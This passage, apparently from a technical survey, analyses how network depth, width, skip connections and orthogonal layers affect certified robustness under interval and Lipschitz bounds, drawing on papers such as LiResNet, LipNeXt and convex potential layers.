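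The training recipe may also have favoured moderate depth. Mao and colleagues describe one schedule for CIFAR-10, with one epoch of ordinary training, 80 of warm-up and 80 at the full radius. A 13-layer network might need a slower warm-up than a seven-layer one.

### The width sweep

Adding neurons to each layer had a different effect. When Mao and colleagues widened CNN-7 from half to 16 times its standard width, certified accuracy on the training images kept rising, though by less with each increase. Tightness fell only gradually.

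The looseness of the initial bounds may explain this. In a linear chain, making every layer 16 times as wide divides the tightness of each pair of layers by four, while adding two layers of 500 neurons divides the tightness of the whole chain by about 320. Training therefore has less looseness to remove after widening a network than after adding layers, unless the chain is already long.

A second argument is that narrow layers make boxes grow. Suppose images with d pixel values vary in only k directions. A linear layer with k neurons can compress each image and a second layer can restore it without error, but a box around the image grows in the process. Mao and colleagues show that if d is large and the k directions are random, IBP multiplies the box's half-width by about 2k/π, and even the smallest correct box grows by a factor of about √(2k/π). For k = 100, these factors are about 64 and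 8. With a full-width layer, the network could copy the image, and the box would not grow.

The next table compares the certified test accuracy of the standard CNN-7 with that of wider versions, listing the standard network first in each entry. The verifier, MN-BaB, combines relaxation with case splitting and ran for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

| Dataset and radius | Width | IBP | SABR | IBP-R |
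|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 4× | 98.10% → 98.23% | 98.20% → 98.32% | not given |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 4× | 93.26% → 93.35% | 93.38% → 93.85% | not given |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2× | 55.85% → 56.18% | 62.84% → 63.28% | 60.87% → 62.03% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 2× | 34.17% → 33.98% | 34.12% → 34.95% | not given |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2× | 19.46% → 19.92% | 21.21% → 21.36% | not given |

Mao and colleagues write that the wider networks improved certified accuracy in every setting, but IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 lost 0.19 points. Most of the gains are below half a point, and Shi and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.32 points between runs of CNN-7 at 8/255. Several of these differences, including the loss, could therefore be due to chance, though the consistent direction of the gains is more convincing than any single gain.

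Widening a network helped much more when it started out narrow. For a fully connected MNIST network with six hidden layers, trained with IBP at a radius of 0.1, going from 100 to 400 neurons per layer raised certified accuracy from 67.71% to 79.89% and lowered tightness from 0.871 to 0.803.

### Tuning networks of five, seven and nine layers

The best depth could change if each network had its own training recipe. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned certified training automatically and compared Pareto fronts instead of single runs. A Pareto front contains the runs that no other run beats on one of standard and certified accuracy without doing worse on the other.

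The search tuned the learning rate, warm-up length, training radius and weight of each loss, among other settings. It ran 100 trials for each of three random seeds. Quick bounds estimated certified accuracy during the search, and a complete verifier then checked the best runs.

Tuning made a large difference even when the network stayed the same. For CNN-7 trained with IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Shi and colleagues reported 66.84% accuracy and 52.85% certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues found a run with 71.40% and 55.54%. For CROWN-IBP, which bounds the output with a linear relaxation built on interval bounds for the hidden layers, they reached 59.86% certified accuracy, compared with 53.97% in the original publication. That publication used a different architecture and an older recipe, but the gain of almost six points is far larger than the gains from doubling CNN-7's width.

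A further experiment at 2/255 compared the standard CNN-7 with wide and narrow versions of it, and with a five-layer CNN-5 and a nine-layer CNN-9. The experiment used four training methods. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises a weighted sum of the IBP loss and the loss under attack.

The wide CNN-7 gave very strong results throughout. The other networks on the combined fronts were as follows:

| Method | Other networks on the front |
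|---|---|
| IBP | one standard CNN-7 |
| CROWN-IBP | one CNN-5 |
| SABR | standard CNN-7s, more than half of the front |
| MTL-IBP | three standard CNN-7s and one CNN-5 |

Kaulen and colleagues do not mention CNN-9 or the narrow CNN-7 among the contributors. Seven layers therefore remained the best depth after tuning, with no reported advantage from nine. The comparison extends the evidence beyond pure IBP to methods that require less tightness, but it does not cover networks with 11 or 13 layers.

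The ranking of widths is less certain. Kaulen and colleagues call the experiment preliminary because they limited the verifier to 300 seconds per image, which may favour smaller networks. In their main experiments on CIFAR-10, cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds left the fronts unchanged, but those experiments used only the standard CNN-7, and a wide network may need more time.

They also tuned on the test images, as is common practice. When they used separate validation images for the standard CNN-7 at 2/255, the fronts were worse for every method. The reported accuracies are therefore too high. A front may also include runs that were lucky, since standard deviations between repeated runs reached 0.5 points. A single CNN-5 on a front is thus weak evidence that five layers are enough.

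### Adding skip paths to the calculation

The theorems of Mao and colleagues cover chains only, and all the networks in these sweeps are chains. A rough calculation shows how a skip path changes the result at initialisation. Take a block x + Gx whose branch G consists of two random linear layers. As in the worked example, IBP multiplies the half-width by 1 + a, where the branch contributes a. If the branch alone has tightness τ, its true contribution is only about τa. The identity contributes 1 to both widths, because a random branch is as likely to reinforce the input as to correct it. The tightness of the block is therefore about

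(1 + τa)/(1 + a).

With τ = 0.056 and a = 0.2, the tightness of a residual block is 0.84. It falls to 0.08 with a = 36, the value for two 64-channel convolutions under the popular initialisation. Smaller weights make a residual block tighter because they shrink the branch relative to the identity, but they don't change the tightness of a chain.

The difference grows with depth. Ten blocks with a = 0.2 multiply the IBP half-width by 1.2¹⁰, or 6.2, while the true half-width grows by about 4%, so the tightness of the stack is about 0.17. Without the skip paths, the same branches would form a 20-layer chain with a tightness below 10⁻¹².

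If the explanation for the peak at seven layers is right, residual networks with small branches should be able to go deeper before training restricts them too much. The Wide-ResNet of 2021 is too shallow to test this prediction. A better test would repeat the sweep from 3 to 13 layers with and without skip paths.

The calculation applies only to random branches and assumes that no normalisation rescales them. Training can produce branches that correct their input. In the scalar example, the branch −0.5x gives a tightness of one third even though it is small and exactly bounded.

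### Skips and depth in graph networks

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) varied both depth and skip connections in graph networks, but for a different kind of attack, in which the attacker changes some of the training labels. The networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, after training on a few labelled nodes. A certificate proves that a prediction stays the same whichever labels the attacker changes, up to a fixed share of them.

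They avoid loose bounds by analysing networks of infinite width. Training such a network with their chosen loss is equivalent to training a support vector machine, a classifier whose training problem is convex. The architecture affects the result only through a fixed measure of similarity between nodes, the neural tangent kernel. A solver can then find the attacker's best choice of labels exactly.

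This setting removes both difficulties that affect certified training on images. The certificate has no slack and training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution, so any remaining effect of skip connections must come from the function the network learns.

Sabanayagam and colleagues compared a plain graph convolutional network with two variants with skip connections, Skip-PC and Skip-α, at one, two and four hidden layers. They describe the variants as consistently as good as the plain network or better. The table shows the average share of test predictions that no permitted change of labels can alter, for networks with one hidden layer.

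| Graph | Labels changed | Plain | Skip-PC | Skip-α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer, two classes | 5% | 65.6% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| Cora-ML, two classes | 5% | 86.4% | 84.4% | 85.2% |
| Synthetic (CSBM) | 15% | 48.0% | 68.1% | 50.1% |
| Synthetic (CSBM) | 30% | 34.7% | 29.3% | 32.0% |

The averages do not support the claim that skip connections never hurt. Both variants are slightly behind the plain network on Cora-ML at 5%, and Skip-PC is 5.4 points behind on the synthetic graphs at 30%. However, these losses are within the variation between the five random seeds, and Skip-PC's standard deviation in the last row is 13.1 points. The gain of 15.6 points on Citeseer is harder to dismiss, although the plain network's standard deviation there is 12.5 points.

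Adding layers usually lowered certified robustness and sometimes made no difference. The one exception was on Cora-ML, where a plain network with four hidden layers did better than one with a single hidden layer when the attacker could change only a few labels. A network with two hidden layers did worse than one with a single layer.

Graph networks often use skip connections to make greater depth possible, because repeated averaging over neighbours makes all nodes look alike. In these experiments, skip connections sometimes improved a network of a given depth, but adding layers to networks with skip connections had little effect on their robustness or reduced it.

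## Linear residual blocks: from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

Like an interval bound, a Lipschitz bound adds the contributions of a skip connection's two paths even when they cancel. In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem by moving the nonlinearity out of the branch. The identity and the convolution then form a single linear map, whose norm they estimate directly. Their linear residual network, LiResNet, was the first to provide deterministic certificates on the 1,000-class ImageNet dataset. It reached 45.6% accuracy and 35.0% certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 36/255.

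All radii in this section are l2 radii. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with a radius of 36/255 can change one colour value by 36 steps, or all 3,072 values by about 0.65 of a step each. With an l-infinity radius of 8/255, the attacker can change every value by 8 steps. The certified accuracies below are therefore not comparable with those for interval bounds.

### The 1 + K bound and how it compounds

A residual block x + g(x) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 + K if its branch g has Lipschitz constant K. When two inputs are a distance d apart, the skip path's outputs are also d apart because it leaves the inputs unchanged, and the branch's outputs are at most Kd apart. By the triangle inequality, the block's outputs are then at most d + Kd = (1 + K)d apart. Luo and colleagues derive this as a special case of their bound for networks with several paths and note that papers from 2019 and 2021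 had already given it.

The bound is exact only if some change to the input moves the outputs of both paths in the same direction and the branch stretches that change by the full factor K. Three branches with K = 0.5, each with a bound of 1.5, show how much direction matters.

| Branch | True constant, one block | Bound, one block | True constant, 12 blocks | Bound, 12 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
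| 0.5x | 1.5 | 1.5 | 130 | 130 |
| 0.5x, rotated by 90° | 1.12 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 130 |
| −0.5x | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.00024 | 130 |

The proven radius is the margin divided by the product of √2 and the Lipschitz constant. For the rotating branch, using the bound after 12 blocks therefore gives a proven radius 34 times smaller than using the true constant would.

A tighter bound for an ordinary residual block is hard to compute because its branch usually has a ReLU between two convolutions. Each pattern of active and inactive ReLUs gives a different linear map, which combines differently with the identity, and there may be exponentially many patterns. In practice, even K is usually an overestimate, because it is the product of the two convolutions' norms.

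Training on the 1 + K bound also pushes correcting branches towards zero, as training on interval bounds does.

### One linear map instead of two paths

LiResNet's block adds the input to a single convolution and applies the nonlinearity to the sum:

σ(x + Conv(x)) = σ((I + W)x),

where W is the matrix of the convolution and biases are left out. Its Lipschitz constant is at most the norm of I + W, meaning the largest factor by which that matrix stretches any vector, provided σ itself never increases distances. With a scalar weight of −0.5, this norm is |1 − 0.5| = 0.5, whereas the formula for separate paths gives 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. For the rotating branch, it gives the true value of 1.12.

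Networks of this kind usually replace the ReLU with MinMax, which takes neurons in pairs and outputs the larger value followed by the smaller. MinMax only reorders values, so it preserves the norm of the gradient, whereas a ReLU sets negative values and their gradients to zero.

Power iteration estimates the norm of a matrix A. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by A and then by the transpose of A, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. The vector turns towards the direction that A stretches most. For a matrix that stretches one direction by 1 and another by 0.9, starting halfway between them gives a first estimate of 0.951, which rises to 0.9986 after ten rounds. Because power iteration approaches the norm from below, stopping too early would make the certified radius too large. A valid certificate needs enough rounds for the remaining error to be negligible.

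LiResNet uses the training method from GloRo, which Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced in 2021. At each step, the program estimates the norm of every block and multiplies the norms to bound the whole network's Lipschitz constant. The loss includes this bound, so gradient descent can lower it directly.

The linear block removes the looseness inside each block but not between blocks, because the bound multiplies the blocks' worst cases even when no single input change produces all of them. Suppose one block doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next block does the opposite. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1, but the product of their norms is 2 × 2 = 4.

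### Whether this is only a convolution

A linear residual block, x + Conv(x), is itself a convolution, because adding the input is the same as adding 1 to the kernel's central weight for each channel. As a function, LiResNet is therefore a plain convolutional network, and its skip connections don't let it represent anything new.

Linear residual blocks and plain convolutions receive different gradients in practice because they start training from different matrices. When W is close to zero, a linear residual block is close to the identity, while a plain convolution with the same small weights shrinks its input to almost nothing. If their combined matrices were the same, their gradients would be too, because adding a constant to a weight doesn't change the derivative. Weight decay, a penalty that pulls trainable weights towards zero, also pulls a linear residual block towards the identity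 and a plain convolution towards zero.

Starting near the identity gives a much tighter bound. A large square matrix of random weights that stretches a typical vector by s stretches its worst-case vector by about 2s. In a plain chain of 12 such layers, the bound is the product of the layers' norms, which is about 2¹², or 4,096, times the typical stretch. As with interval bounds, making the weights smaller doesn't reduce this ratio. With the identity added and s = 0.05, each block has a norm of at most 1.1 and barely changes a typical vector's length, so the bound after 12 blocks is at most about three times the typical stretch.

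A plain convolution initialized to the identity, or to any other orthogonal matrix, would get the same benefit because it preserves length. LiResNet's success is therefore evidence that training should start from layers that nearly preserve length, but not that a network needs two separate paths.

### Results, and what contributed to them

*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) describes deep architectures as impractical for Lipschitz certification before LiResNet. Adding linear blocks and channels increased the network's capacity, but with diminishing returns beyond about a dozen blocks and 512 channels. Even at that size, the network could not overfit CIFAR-10's training images.

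The next table compares certified accuracy at 36/255. SLL and Sandwich are two other Lipschitz methods from 2023. CHORD LiResNet is the larger version from *A Recipe*, with additional dense (fully connected) layers.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo (2021) | 58.4% | not given | 22.4% | not given |
| SLL | 65.8% | 36.5% | 23.2% | not given |
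| Sandwich | not given | 35.3% | 24.7% | not given |
| LiResNet | 70.0% | 41.5% | 33.6% | 35.0% |
| CHORD LiResNet | 78.1% | 50.1% | 37.0% | 38.3% |

LiResNet is 11.6 points ahead of GloRo on CIFAR-10, but the block is not the only change. Unlike the networks above it in the table, LiResNet also trained on images generated by a diffusion model, except on ImageNet.

When Hu and colleagues trained CHORD LiResNet without generated images, its certified accuracy fell from 78.1% to 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 50.1% to 39.0% on CIFAR-100. They suggest that generated images help because they are easier to classify on average, so a network with limited capacity uses less of it on outliers. For Tiny-ImageNet, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) lists 26.2% for an 83-million-parameter LiResNet without generated images. That is only 1.5 points above Sandwich, compared with the original LiResNet's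 lead of 8.9 points in the table.

Hu, Zou and colleagues also introduced a new loss, Efficient Margin Maximization (EMMA), which penalises the worst case for every wrong class at once. Suppose the true class scores 3.0 and two wrong classes score 2.9 and 2.8. A loss that targets only the highest-scoring wrong class pushes down the one at 2.9 until it falls below 2.8, then switches to the other. With ImageNet's 999 wrong classes, the target could change at almost every step. This may be why penalising all the wrong classes together stabilises training.

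The headline results combine the linear block with EMMA, so they can't be credited to the block alone. *LipNeXt* includes a comparison from a 2025 paper on orthogonal layers that helps to limit how much of the gain could come from the block. It covers seven ways of controlling the Lipschitz constant of the backbone, the main stack of layers, in networks of 59 to 83 million parameters trained with generated images. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 ranged from 76.4% to 78.3%. Norm regularisation, the method LiResNet uses, reached 78.1%, about the same as two orthogonal designs at 78.2% and 78.3%.

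LiResNet reached 35.0% on ImageNet without generated images. But the earlier methods have no ImageNet results, so we can't directly measure how much worse a plain network would have done with the same loss and computing budget.

Deterministic certificates also come with lower accuracy than randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, randomised smoothing reached 65.5% certified accuracy, compared with 52.2% for CHORD LiResNet. But smoothing's certificates hold only with high probability, usually with an error rate of 0.1%, and each one requires thousands of passes through the network.

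### Why the remedy doesn't extend to Transformers

Vision Transformers also use residual blocks, so Hu, Zou and colleagues present the looseness at skip connections as a problem for them too. Combining the identity with a linear layer would remove this looseness only where the branch is linear. A more basic problem is that attention layers, which mix information between image patches, have no finite Lipschitz constant, because the mixing weights depend on products of the inputs.

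No constant bounds the slope of attention for all inputs, as an example with three patches shows. Let the patches have the single values q, a and −a, and let attention weight each patch in proportion to the exponential of its product with q. At q = 0, all three weights are equal and the output for the first patch is 0. The slope of that output with respect to q at that point is (2a² + 1)/3, which grows without limit as a increases, from 67 for a = 10 to 6,667 for a = 100.

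*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes several replacements for ordinary attention that do have a Lipschitz constant. One scores patches by their squared distance instead of their product, but its bound gets worse as the number of patches grows. Another, LipsFormer, replaces every component of the Transformer and multiplies the residual branches by weights. Brau and colleagues know of no Transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and consider these designs more useful for stabilising training than for certification.

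### More blocks or different layers

*A Recipe* starts from LiResNet's diminishing returns from depth. Hu and colleagues hypothesise that looseness in the bounds of individual blocks compounds as blocks are stacked, so training has to regularise a very deep network too strongly. If each block's bound were 5% too high, the network's bound would be inflated by a factor of 1.8 with 12 blocks and 5.8 with 36. The hypothesis resembles Mao and colleagues' explanation for why their IBP networks did worse beyond seven layers.

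They therefore tried other kinds of layer instead of more convolutional blocks. The percentages are certified accuracies at 36/255.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet with 12 blocks | 70.0% | 41.5% |
| With 8 spatial MLP blocks at the end | 70.2% | 41.2% |
| With a spatial MLP block after every convolution | 70.3% | 41.7% |
| With 8 dense layers | 73.4% | 43.6% |
| With 16 dense layers | 73.7% | 44.0% |
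| With 8 dense layers and an orthogonal neck | 74.5% | 44.9% |
| With 8 CHORD layers and an orthogonal neck | 75.6% | 46.5% |
| The same network with better generated data | 78.1% | 50.1% |

A spatial MLP replaces attention with fixed weights that mix all positions in the image. It is also a linear residual block, with a Lipschitz constant equal to the norm of I + W. Adding it hardly helped, so a new layer type alone is not enough. Dense layers helped much more, but their returns soon diminished. Eight of them, with 2,048 neurons each, add about 34 million weights, and another eight improved results by only 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on CIFAR-100.

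The neck is the part of the network that turns the convolutional features into a vector. Making its dense layers orthogonal added another 1.1 points on CIFAR-10. A CHORD (Cholesky-orthogonalised residual dense) layer converts I + V, where V is a trainable matrix, into an orthogonal matrix, which has a norm of exactly 1. The product of several orthogonal matrices also has a norm of exactly 1, so multiplying the layers' norms gives a tight bound.

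The improvement from CHORD layers fits the hypothesis about looseness, but it doesn't show that the residual form is responsible. With the final data recipe, CHORD layers and layers built from a matrix exponential both reached 78.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 77.0% for ordinary dense layers with norm regularisation. The matrix exponential has no skip connection, but it also gives the identity when its trainable matrix is zero, so both kinds of layer start near the identity if their parameters start small. Hu and colleagues did not measure how loose the network's bound was at different depths, which would test their hypothesis more directly.

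### LipNeXt: orthogonal layers without a skip path

LipNeXt, from January 2026, relies on orthogonal matrices throughout and has one to two billion parameters in its largest versions. Its block takes a grid of image positions with C channels each and processes it as follows:

1. It adds a learned number to each position, which tells later layers where in the image they are.
2. It multiplies the channels at each position by an orthogonal matrix R.
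3. It shifts a quarter of the channels by one position, a sixteenth in each of four directions.
4. It multiplies by the transpose of R, which undoes step 2 for everything that has not moved.
5. It multiplies by a second orthogonal matrix M and adds a bias.
6. It takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.

LipNeXt has no skip path because its blocks never add their input to their output. Step 1 adds the same number for every image, so that number cancels when two inputs are compared. None of the steps can increase the distance between two inputs, so the network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 at any depth.

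The shifts replace convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a kernel can only shift the image and possibly flip its sign. By contrast, a kernel that averages neighbouring pixels loses information because it turns the alternating pattern 1, −1, 1, −1 into zeros.

An ordinary gradient step would change the norms of R and M, so LipNeXt keeps them orthogonal by multiplying each matrix by a small rotation. The exact rotation is the exponential of a matrix A, but computing it at every step would take too long, so LipNeXt uses I + A + A²/2 for small steps. In two dimensions with steps of 0.01 radians, I + A alone would increase lengths by 0.005% per step, or 65% after 10,000 steps if all the errors accumulated. Adding the squared term reduces the total increase to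 about 0.001%. Once per epoch, LipNeXt also replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Brau and colleagues know of no comparable update for convolution kernels.

LipNeXt has no skip connections, but some of its operations pass part of the signal through unchanged. Steps 2 to 4 act as the identity on the three quarters of the channels that don't shift. When Hu and colleagues shifted all the channels, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 67.4%, which they attribute to lost positional information. Taking the absolute value of every channel, instead of three quarters, lowered accuracy from 73.2% to 72.5%. They attribute this to the loss of an identity mapping, but a 0.7-point difference between single runs is weak evidence.

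### What LipNeXt's depth experiments show

The depth experiments used 400 of ImageNet's classes and a radius of 1, about seven times the usual 36/255. In one series, every network had 2,048 channels, so deeper networks also had more parameters. In the other, deeper networks had fewer channels, which kept each network at about one billion parameters.

| Blocks | Accuracy, 2,048 channels | Certified, 2,048 channels | Accuracy, 1 billion parameters | Certified, 1 billion parameters |
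|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30.7% | 22.4% | 49.5% | 28.6% |
| 16 | 43.5% | 24.7% | 50.4% | 29.2% |
| 32 | 45.8% | 26.2% | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| 64 | 47.0% | 26.9% | 51.2% | 29.6% |
| 128 | 47.5% | 26.8% | 50.1% | 28.9% |

With 2,048 channels, LipNeXt's certified accuracy rises with depth up to 64 blocks and then levels off. Depth helps partly for a reason unrelated to bounds. Each block moves information by only one position, so after eight blocks a feature can depend only on positions at most eight steps away.

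Hu and colleagues conclude from the one-billion-parameter series that 32 blocks are best. But a network with 128 blocks and 2,048 channels has about one billion parameters, so the last row lists the same configuration twice. Its two certified accuracies differ by 2.1 points, more than the 1.4-point spread across the one-billion-parameter series. Unless the two series used different training settings, the best depth is uncertain.

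Increasing width gave steadier gains than increasing depth. At 32 blocks, widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, and each doubling of the parameter count added between 1.6 and 2.0 points. Successive doublings of the number of blocks added 2.3, 1.5, and 0.7 points, then nothing.

Even so, a LipNeXt network with 128 blocks and no skip path trained successfully, while Mao and colleagues' plain IBP networks did worse beyond seven layers. The type of bound could explain much of this difference. Orthogonal layers keep the l2 bound at 1 at any depth, but Krukowski and colleagues showed that these layers make interval bounds grow exponentially. LipNeXt's result therefore isn't evidence that interval training would work without skip paths at this depth.

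### LipNeXt and LiResNet at the same radius

On the full ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for each radius. BRONet, from 2025, is a convolutional network with orthogonal layers.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Accuracy, 36/255 | Certified, 36/255 | Accuracy, radius 1 | Certified, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
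| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% | not given | not given |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | not given | not given |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The largest LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 6.2 points higher than LiResNet's at radius 36/255 and 8.2 points higher at radius 1, but it has about 40 times as many parameters. At radius 36/255, BRONet trained with generated images comes within 0.5 points of the largest LipNeXt with less than a twentieth of its parameters.

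LipNeXt makes it practical to train a one-billion-parameter model. Each epoch takes 8.9 minutes on eight H100 processors, compared with 5.3 minutes for the much smaller LiResNet. LipNeXt can train with 16-bit numbers, whereas LiResNet sometimes overflowed at that precision and needed 32 bits.

On the smaller datasets, LipNeXt and LiResNet can be compared at similar sizes and without generated images. A LipNeXt with 64 million parameters reached 71.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255, compared with 69.8% for a LiResNet with 83 million. LipNeXt also led on CIFAR-100 (41.3% to 40.2%) and Tiny-ImageNet (32.0% to 26.2%). It used the EMMA loss and followed the training recipe of the larger LiResNet, so a better loss can't explain its lead. A network whose layers preserve length by construction can therefore match or beat LiResNet without any skip path, although the two designs also differ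 in their optimiser, number of blocks and way of mixing positions.

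## Residual layers built to have Lipschitz constant 1

LiResNet avoids the 1 + K bound by removing the ReLU from the branch, and LipNeXt avoids it by removing the skip path. A residual block can also keep both and still have an l2-Lipschitz constant of at most 1, provided the branch always works against its input. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, introduced such a block, the convex potential layer (CPL):

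x − (2/‖W‖²)·Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b).

Here ‖W‖ is the same norm of W that LiResNet uses. The branch can have a Lipschitz constant of up to 2, so the 1 + K bound for the block is 3. The smallest network that Meunier and colleagues trained has 27 of these layers, and multiplying their bounds would give about 8 trillion, while the proven bound is 1.

### Why the layer never increases distances

With a single input, W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2ReLU(x). Negative inputs pass through unchanged and positive inputs change sign, so the output is −|x|. Its slope is 1 or −1, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1. The bound of 3 allows for a branch that adds twice the input to the skip path, but this branch can only subtract.

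In general, the branch is a gradient. Let wᵢ be the incoming weights of neuron i, and let

f(x) = ½ Σᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)².

This function is convex (it curves upwards or is flat in every direction), and its gradient is Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b). The layer therefore takes one step of gradient descent on f, with step size 2/‖W‖². Gradient descent on a convex function doesn't move two points farther apart unless the step is long enough to overshoot.

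The proof compares two inputs x and y. Let d = x − y, let s be the difference between their ReLU outputs, and let g = Wᵀs be the difference between their gradients.

1. When a ReLU's input changes, its output changes in the same direction and by no more. So (Wd)ᵢ·sᵢ ≥ sᵢ² for every neuron, and adding these up gives d·g ≥ |s|².
2. Wᵀ stretches s by at most ‖W‖, so |s|² ≥ |g|²/‖W‖². Together with the first step, this gives d·g ≥ |g|²/‖W‖².
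3. After a step of size h, the squared distance is |d − hg|² = |d|² − 2h(d·g) + h²|g|², which is at most |d|² − h(2/‖W‖² − h)|g|².

For any h between 0 and 2/‖W‖², the subtracted term is not negative, so the distance can't grow. The layer uses h = 2/‖W‖², the largest step for which this argument holds.

Meunier and colleagues found the convex potential layer by treating a residual network as a flow in continuous time, with each block advancing the flow by one step. Moving downhill on a convex function never separates nearby points, and neither does rotating. The convex potential layer is a discrete version of the downhill motion. Rotation is harder to discretise because adding a rotated copy of the input to the input produces a longer vector, as in the rotating branch whose true constant was 1.12. Two existing layers without skip paths avoid this lengthening by computing an orthogonal matrix.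 The Cayley layer uses a matrix inverse, and SOC (skew orthogonal convolution) uses a matrix exponential.

### A sharper bound for ordinary residual layers

The proof needs a branch of one particular form. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, give a bound for any layer of the form Hx + Gφ(Wx), where H acts on the skip path and φ is the activation function. For the ReLU, it follows from the identity ReLU(t) = t/2 + |t|/2. The first half is linear, so it can be merged with the skip path:

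Hx + G·ReLU(Wx) = (H + GW/2)x + ½G|Wx|.

The Lipschitz constant is then at most

‖H + GW/2‖ + ½‖G‖‖W‖.

The usual product of weight norms gives the bound ‖H‖ + ‖G‖‖W‖, and Fazlyab and colleagues prove that their bound is never larger. It can be smaller because it adds H and GW/2 before taking a norm, which lets them cancel, as the identity and the convolution do in LiResNet.

The next table applies both bounds to four small layers.

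| Layer | True constant | Sharper bound | Multiplied norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| x − 2ReLU(x) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| x − 0.5ReLU(x) + 0.5ReLU(−x) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| x + 0.5ReLU(x) − 0.5ReLU(−x) | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| (x₁ − 2ReLU(x₁), x₂) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In the first row, H = 1, G = −2 and W = 1, so the bound is |1 − 1| + ½·2·1 = 1, which is exact.

The second row is the correcting block from the worked example. Its two neurons give ‖W‖ = √2, ‖G‖ = 1/√2 and GW = −1, so the bound is |1 − 0.5| + 0.5 = 1. This is still loose, for the same reason as in the zonotope calculation. Exactly one of the two ReLUs is on, so the true slope is 0.5. A bound that treats the ReLUs as independent must also allow for both being off, which would make the slope 1, so no bound of that kind can be lower than 1 here.

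The third row shows that the sharper bound is no improvement when the branch reinforces its input. In the fourth row, the layer flips the sign of x₁ when it is positive and leaves x₂ unchanged. The linear part has norm 1 because of x₂, and the rest has norm 1 because of x₁. The bound adds these norms to get 2, although the two parts act on different coordinates. For convex potential layers in general, the sharper bound lies between 1 and 2, so it can't replace the convexity proof.

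Fazlyab and colleagues also extend the bound across layers by multiplying the matrices of successive layers before taking norms. The number of norm calculations grows with the square of the depth, although many can run in parallel. On their trained networks, the average bound on the difference between two class scores, computed from the whole network's constant, fell from 2,760 to 420 on MNIST, from 140 to 23 on CIFAR-10 and from 2,057 to 60 on Tiny-ImageNet.

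Those networks have no skip connections, so the experiments don't measure how much a better bound would help residual networks, but they do show that it can make up for a lack of depth. A plain network with six convolutional and two fully connected layers reached 64.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, compared with 58.4% for GloRo on the same architecture. Part of that gain may come from a new loss. On Tiny-ImageNet the method reached 18.0%, below the 22.4% that Fazlyab and colleagues list for GloRo in their table, although they call their result on par with the state of the art.

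### Layers from a matrix inequality

LipSDP, a related method from 2019, is more precise than the sharper bound. As Luo and colleagues describe, it turns the search for a Lipschitz constant into a semidefinite programme, an optimisation problem with a constraint on the signs of a matrix's eigenvalues. Solving one during training is impractical for large networks. Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, instead look for formulas that satisfy the constraint for every choice of weights, so no solver is needed.

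Their condition involves a diagonal matrix T with one positive entry per neuron. If T − WWᵀ has no negative eigenvalue, then two layers have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1:

- a plain layer, WᵀT^(−1/2)x + b
- a residual layer, x − 2WᵀT⁻¹ReLU(Wx + b).

Each way of choosing T thus gives a plain layer and a residual counterpart. Setting every entry of T to ‖W‖² gives spectral normalisation, which divides a layer by its norm, and the convex potential layer. Setting each entry to the sum of the absolute values in the corresponding row of WWᵀ gives a plain layer called AOL (almost-orthogonal layer). Araujo and colleagues add a trainable positive number qᵢ for each neuron and call the residual version SLL (SDP-based Lipschitz layer), with

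Tᵢᵢ = Σⱼ |WWᵀ|ᵢⱼ·qⱼ/qᵢ.

A separate entry for each neuron matters when the neurons' weights differ in size. Suppose one neuron multiplies x₁ by 1 and another multiplies x₂ by 0.1. A convex potential layer scales both by the larger norm, so it turns a positive x₂ into 0.98x₂, and the second neuron has little effect. SLL scales each neuron by its own norm and outputs −|x₁| and −|x₂|.

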